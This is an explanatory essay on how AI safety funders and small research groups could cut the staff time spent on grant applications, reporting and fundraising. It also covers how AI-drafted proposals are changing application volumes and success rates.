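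### One application for several funders

Suppose three funders each require a 15-hour application and each approve a quarter of the applications they receive. A group that writes three separate applications spends an average of 60 hours per grant won. If all three funders accept the same application, the average falls to 20 hours. This saving is the same whether or not the funders tend to agree, but the group's chance of winning no grant rises from 42 percent if they decide independently to 75 percent if they always agree.

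In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes close to this. In its 2026 main round, twelve recommenders could evaluate every eligible application. The same form also went to the people who make SFF's faster Speculation Grants, and it let applicants request a matching pledge, a promise to match gifts from other donors. SFF announced Jaan Tallinn as the round's only funder, but it may also show an application to other funders that might be interested.

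A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months. Past grantees have to write a new application for each round, and the recommenders change from round to round. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has won a Speculation Grant, but they don't have to evaluate it fully. SFF doesn't pay grants itself (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so a successful group also has to deal with whoever does.

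A first-time applicant can also lose a lot of time before anyone reads the form. Clark's *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* describes applying to SFF's 2026 round as a new company. Clark wasted hours filling in the long attachment for charities before discovering that companies need a different one. SFF also requires companies to have a bank account, and an online bank rejected Clark's company. An established nonprofit would have avoided most of this. The link that lets applicants edit their answers after submitting was more useful. A recommender who had publicly offered to check descriptions for clarity told Clark that this one was too abstract, and Clark used the link to rewrite it before the deadline.

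Over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past SFF rounds had received a Speculation Grant, which is unsurprising because the grant is the normal way into a round. Clark also repeats the common misreading that over 95 percent of applicants for Speculation Grants get one. A director can't tell from SFF's figure how many applicants don't get into a round.

The Nonlinear Network, which started in 2023, let dozens of AI safety funders read a single application. Each funder could still ask its own questions and do its own checks, so a network like this mostly saves time spent writing applications.

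Funders could also share their conclusions. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF why it hadn't fully funded particular groups. SFF would then know whether Coefficient had doubts about a group or hadn't got to it yet, without the group having to explain. But SFF would hear any doubts before the group could answer them. Sharing conclusions therefore makes it more likely that all of a group's funders will turn it down, a risk that is small when funders share only applications.

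### Shorter forms, existing documents and lighter reports

With a short first form, applicants rejected at that stage have less to write. But applicants may not know how much the form decides. When one AI safety funder limited its first form to 2,000 characters for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, a reader asked how much the decision would depend on those characters and whether applicants could link to a longer plan. The funder had said it might decide directly after the form. An applicant who thinks the form may decide everything can easily spend a day on 2,000 characters. A funder can prevent this by stating what the first stage decides.

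Funders can shorten the next step by accepting documents that applicants already have. Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes including AI, publishes its audited accounts and a breakdown of its spending, so a funder could read those. The academic who tracked the hours for each proposal found that research plans are harder to reuse. To save applicants time, a funder has to accept a plan written for someone else, even if it includes material the funder doesn't need and lacks a few details it wanted.

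Lighter reporting saves the fewest hours per grant, but the saving is certain because every grantee has to report. If a group with five funders spends six hours a year on each funder's report and replaces each report with a one-hour call, it saves 25 hours, or $3,750 at $150 an hour. But the funders lose a written record of what their grants achieved, which matters more in research than in most fields because funders already have trouble telling which grants worked. Sending one annual report to all five funders would keep the record and still save most of those hours.

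### Firm decision dates

A promised decision date lets a director plan hiring during the wait and stop writing follow-up emails, though it doesn't reduce the hours spent on the application. JJ Hepburn wanted AI safety funders to promise dates they could easily meet, and Oliver Habryka objected that some grants can't wait. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes a design that dealt with both concerns. The fund aimed to answer within 60 days, and applicants in a hurry could tick a box and explain why. A separate group of evaluators could fund them immediately. The fund would later raise or lower each evaluator's budget according to how good their fast grants looked.

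A funder needs staff to keep such a promise. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former leader of that fund blamed many of its problems on a team that worked part-time alongside other jobs. Nobody formally managed the evaluators, so it was hard to rely on anyone to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. A fund in that position would probably miss the dates it announced.

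### The shortage of grantmakers

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. He had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker. The estimate took him 20 minutes and he had little confidence in it. Counting program leaders and advisers would raise it to between 70 and 90. If the field gives out $1.85 billion in 2026, the total of Manifund's figures, each of the 30 to 60 must direct an average of $31 million to $62 million.

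The shortage of grantmakers lengthens waits. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund sit in a queue too long or get rejected, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them. Coefficient also closed its open call on AI governance, partly to free staff to find founders and start new organizations, which Muehlhauser wrote takes far more staff time per dollar than judging proposals. He added that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another year.

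Even a small shortfall in staff makes a queue grow. If a team can investigate 40 grant applications a year and receives 50, ten are left over after one year. Those ten take three months to investigate, so the next applicant waits that long before anyone starts. After two years, the wait is six months.

Small groups probably wait longest. A grantmaker who has to direct $31 million to $62 million in 48 working weeks needs to commit about $650,000 to $1.3 million a week, so spending a week investigating a $100,000 grant puts them far behind, unless the group might grow into something much larger.

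Not everyone accepts that there is a shortage. Both accounts were meant to recruit grantmakers, so Hazell and Muehlhauser had a reason to stress the need for them. Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes judged applications for SFF, pointed out that SFF hires people for a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient can't do it too. Muehlhauser replied that his new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and creating new projects, which usually takes much more time and background knowledge than responding to applications. He was willing to hire people straight from university, but could take only so many before he needed more managers.

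Marcus Abramovitch instead compared headcounts, assuming about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organization has ten staff, that is fewer than three organizations per grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that much of the job is drawing new people into the field, so the current ratio doesn't show whether grantmakers are scarce. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and thought some grantmakers should perhaps work on AI safety themselves.

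The two sides disagree mainly about what grantmakers should spend their time on. Neither side attributes a small group's wait for a renewal to a lack of money. The quickest way to shorten that wait would be a less thorough review of grants the funder already knows well. Hazell said in June that funders had started to investigate less rigorously than a year before. Training more grantmakers will take longer. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, mentions one attempt, a course on the fundamentals of AI safety grantmaking that BlueDot was preparing this summer.

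### Whether formal criteria would save time

Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy closed after eight funders turned it down, argued in June 2025 that AI safety funders choose grants too informally. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 American counties. Applicants there knew in advance how many points each result was worth. A housing program, for example, could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged. Independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted, and the final scores were public.

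Green-Lowe found nothing similar at the five AI safety funders he examined, and nobody on their AI safety teams who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. Their rejection emails to him contained no scores. The Long-Term Future Fund did rate applications from −5 to +5, but it had no written rules for what earned a point. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned down the work or changed his plans. His account is the best reason to think criteria would save time, since people who can see they won't qualify don't have to apply.

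One grantmaker worried that groups would try to inflate their scores, for instance by booking hundreds of pointless meetings if funders counted meetings with Congress. Green-Lowe replied that funders can also score the quality of meetings and overrule a score that looks wrong. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-run fund has formal criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with published examples. Another grantmaker had once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant reduces the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates too hard to get right. Green-Lowe also suggested that funders hire more staff. Habryka replied that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, and that a fund spends nearly as long assessing a part-time candidate as a full-time one but gets only a fraction of the working hours.

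Green-Lowe's case is stronger for telling applicants what a funder wants than for scoring them, because applicants have to supply the evidence for the scores. Suppose 100 groups would each spend 30 hours on an application, or 3,000 hours in total. If 40 of them read the funder's published criteria and decide not to apply, the other 60 still have to document how they meet each criterion. If that adds ten hours per application, the total falls to 2,400. If it adds 20, the total is back to 3,000, and the groups with a real chance do more work than before. A reader of Muehlhauser's post mentioned 75-page applications for space technology, an example of how long applications to formal competitions can get.

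Funders can give some feedback without taking up applicants' time. The Mozilla Foundation rejected Clark, one of more than 1,000 applicants for ten places, in an email that gave the acceptance rate and described what the strongest applications had in common. Clark used that advice in the SFF application. A funder can write such an email once and send it to everyone it turns down.

### Partial lotteries

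In a partial lottery, a funder removes weak applications and draws the winners at random from the rest. Gross and Bergstrom recommended this so that applicants would gain less from extra polish. Schweiger and colleagues review evidence that a draw would lose little accuracy. Reviewers of the same proposal often disagree, and they seem better at separating good proposals from flawed ones than at ranking the best. The best rejected applicants later do about as well as the winners in publications and citations.

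The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its small Explorer Grants since 2013. In a survey of applicants, most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent applying. Applicants still had to pass review to enter the draw, and few would put less work into that step just because luck decides the rest. To save applicants' time, a funder probably has to shorten the form as well.

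A lottery saves more of the funder's time, which matters when grantmakers are scarce. In the grantmaking.ai round, which funded 33 of 581 applications, reviewers could have stopped after finding, say, 150 good ones and drawn the 33 winners from those, giving each a 22 percent chance. But a random draw suits small one-time grants much better than renewals, because a group of ten people can't plan its payroll around those odds.

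### Recording hours and testing a source

A small group can find out which funders take the most staff time, even though it can't make them change their forms. Few directors know which ones do. Schweiger and colleagues warn that people's reports of how they use their time are often inaccurate, so it is better to record the hours as they are worked. Spending ten minutes a week on this adds up to less than nine hours a year, which is worthwhile if it leads the group to drop one funder that takes too much time. The record should include failed applications, since the time spent on them is part of the work of winning each grant.

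A group can shorten its search by testing each funder's interest before making a full approach. If two of ten possible funders would give after 60 hours of work on each, approaching all ten takes 600 hours, or 300 per grant. The group could instead start with five hours on each, for an introduction and one frank conversation about whether the funder supports this kind of work. If this rules out five of the eight that would refuse, the group spends the remaining 55 hours on each of the other five. The two grants then take 325 hours, 50 for testing and 275 for the full approaches.

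The test can lead a group to drop a funder too early. If it also rules out one of the two that would have given, the remaining grant takes 270 hours. That is still slightly less time per grant than approaching everyone, but the group gains one new funder instead of two. A group that wants protection more than money should therefore set a test that is easy to pass, and decide before starting how many hours it will spend without encouragement.

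### Minimum gift sizes

Rethink Priorities suggests that donors give at least $50, to keep its administrative costs low. If staff time costs $150 an hour, $50 pays for 20 minutes. Most gifts take much less time, because the donation site Every.org takes the payment and emails the receipt. But a gift that comes with a question, a paper check or a request about how to spend it can easily take 20 minutes.

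Minimum gifts are larger for arrangements that take more work. Canadian donors who want a tax deduction can go through a local partner if they give at least $2,000 to certain causes, and donors using the German charity Effektiv Spenden must give more than 5,000 euros or Swiss francs. If one of these arrangements took three hours of staff time, that time would cost 22 percent of a $2,000 gift but 90 percent of a $500 one.

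The $50 minimum is only a suggestion, which seems wise because many major donors begin with a small gift, and a firm minimum would turn them away to save a few minutes. Limiting the attention small gifts get makes more sense than refusing them. Rethink Priorities does something like this when donors want to support a particular project. It can usually raise that project's budget by the exact amount of a large gift, but warns that this may not be practical for a small one.

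### Hiring a fundraiser

A fundraiser can pay for the post by freeing other people's time, by raising more money, or both. Suppose the group of ten hires one for $145,000 a year and no longer needs its $25,000 grant writer, so the net cost is $120,000. Its director and researchers currently spend $75,000 worth of time on fundraising, or about 4.2 cents for each dollar of the group's $1.8 million income. If the fundraiser takes over half of that work and other groups spend time at the same rate, the hire breaks even at these incomes:

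| Extra money the fundraiser brings in | Staff hours valued at their pay | Staff hours valued at three times their pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.8 million | $1.9 million |
| 5 percent of income | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 10 percent of income | $1.0 million | $740,000 |

Hiring a fundraiser therefore makes sense for the group of ten only if it expects them to raise more money, or if it values its leaders' hours at over three times their pay. If an hour of staff time is worth $150, the fundraiser would have to free 800 hours a year to cover the cost of the hire, and the director and researchers spend only about 884 hours a year on fundraising altogether.

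The new hire may take over less than half the work. In the 2001 survey of American charities, directors were more involved in fundraising where there was a professional fundraiser. If the new hire takes over only a quarter, the incomes in the first row double. The table is also based on the assumption that fundraising takes more time as income grows. A group that gets $6 million from three funders might have less fundraising work than the group of ten, and no reason to hire anyone.

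How much a fundraiser can take over from the director depends on what funders want to discuss. Hazell says that grantmakers judge whether this team can carry out its plan. They also suggest changes to the strategy, propose new hires and ask for a budget that expands one project and shrinks another, and a fundraiser can't agree to these requests. The director should expect to lead the first serious conversation, any discussion of strategy or growth, and the call in which a funder explains its doubts.

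Besides the routine paperwork, a fundraiser can find possible funders, collect documents for due diligence and arrange payment. Rethink Priorities divides the work roughly this way. People considering a large gift write to its development team, which connects them with the colleague who can best answer their questions.

### Proposals drafted with AI

AI tools speed up the writing, which is a large part of the work in most applications, but they help much less with deciding what to propose or getting to know a funder. How many hours they save is less clear than the growth in applications. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), 12 research funders received an average of 57 percent more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Applications for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent.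 James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute told the magazine for *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that growth seems to have sped up in early 2026.

AI is only one cause of falling success rates. Science|Business reports that several factors contributed to success rates falling as low as 2 percent in some calls of the EU's Horizon Europe program. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the funding rate for established researchers fell from 27 to 20 percent in 2025. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* attributes a similar fall among newer researchers partly to more applicants. NIH also had to start paying for multiyear grants in one lump sum, which left less money for new ones.

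The best evidence on quality comes from a study of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. Its main finding was that proposals written with AI had less original ideas and were more likely to resemble earlier projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). But at NIH, proposals with stronger signs of AI use were more likely to get funding, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026). Those projects also led to more papers, though not to more highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI use made no significant difference to funding or publications. These are correlations, and researchers who adopted AI early may have been more productive anyway.

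Even if AI improves each proposal, it can leave applicants as a group worse off. A funder with money for 20 grants still makes 20 grants when it receives 57 percent more applications, so a success rate of 25 percent falls to 16 percent. The table shows the effect on the invented $20,000 grant if AI cuts the time to apply from 30 hours to 15, with an hour still worth $100.

| Who uses AI | Success rate | Hours this group spends applying | Expected net grant |
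|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 30 | $1,750 |
| Only this group | 25% | 15 | $3,250 |
| Everybody | 16% | 15 | $1,530 |
| Everybody except this group | 16% | 30 | $30 |

Each group does better by using AI whatever the others do, but if every group uses it, they all end up with less than they started with. Their applications take half as long, but they need more than six, instead of four, to win a grant. The funder also has 57 percent more to read, so unless it adds staff, everyone waits longer for an answer.

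Polished writing also becomes less useful to funders for judging proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* describes weaker proposals improving while the best stay the same, which makes them harder to tell apart. Funders may then rely more on track records, references and conversations. That would favor groups they already know, and replace writing, which directors can delegate, with meetings they must attend themselves.

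Some funders have begun to limit applications. Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted at most six a year from each principal investigator, counting renewals and resubmissions, with exceptions for training and conference grants. It introduced the cap after investigators submitted large numbers of applications, some of which may have come from AI tools (NIH, 2025). In a second notice, NIH (2025) says the cap will affect relatively few people. The cap can stop one person from submitting 40 proposals, but it can't do much if thousands of people each submit one more than they used to. The astronomers and psychologists the von Hippels surveyed submitted only about one a year, well below the cap.

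The cap still applies to the current round. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* also requires investigators to certify that an application contains their own ideas and that AI did not substantially develop it. A small group applying to a private foundation will rarely face either rule, but it should check the foundation's rules before using AI to draft anything.

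AI saves such a group time most reliably on work that isn't part of a competition for funding. If it cuts the time needed for a report from ten hours to five, or adapts an existing budget to the template of a funder that has already agreed to give, the group keeps all the time saved, no matter how many other groups do the same.
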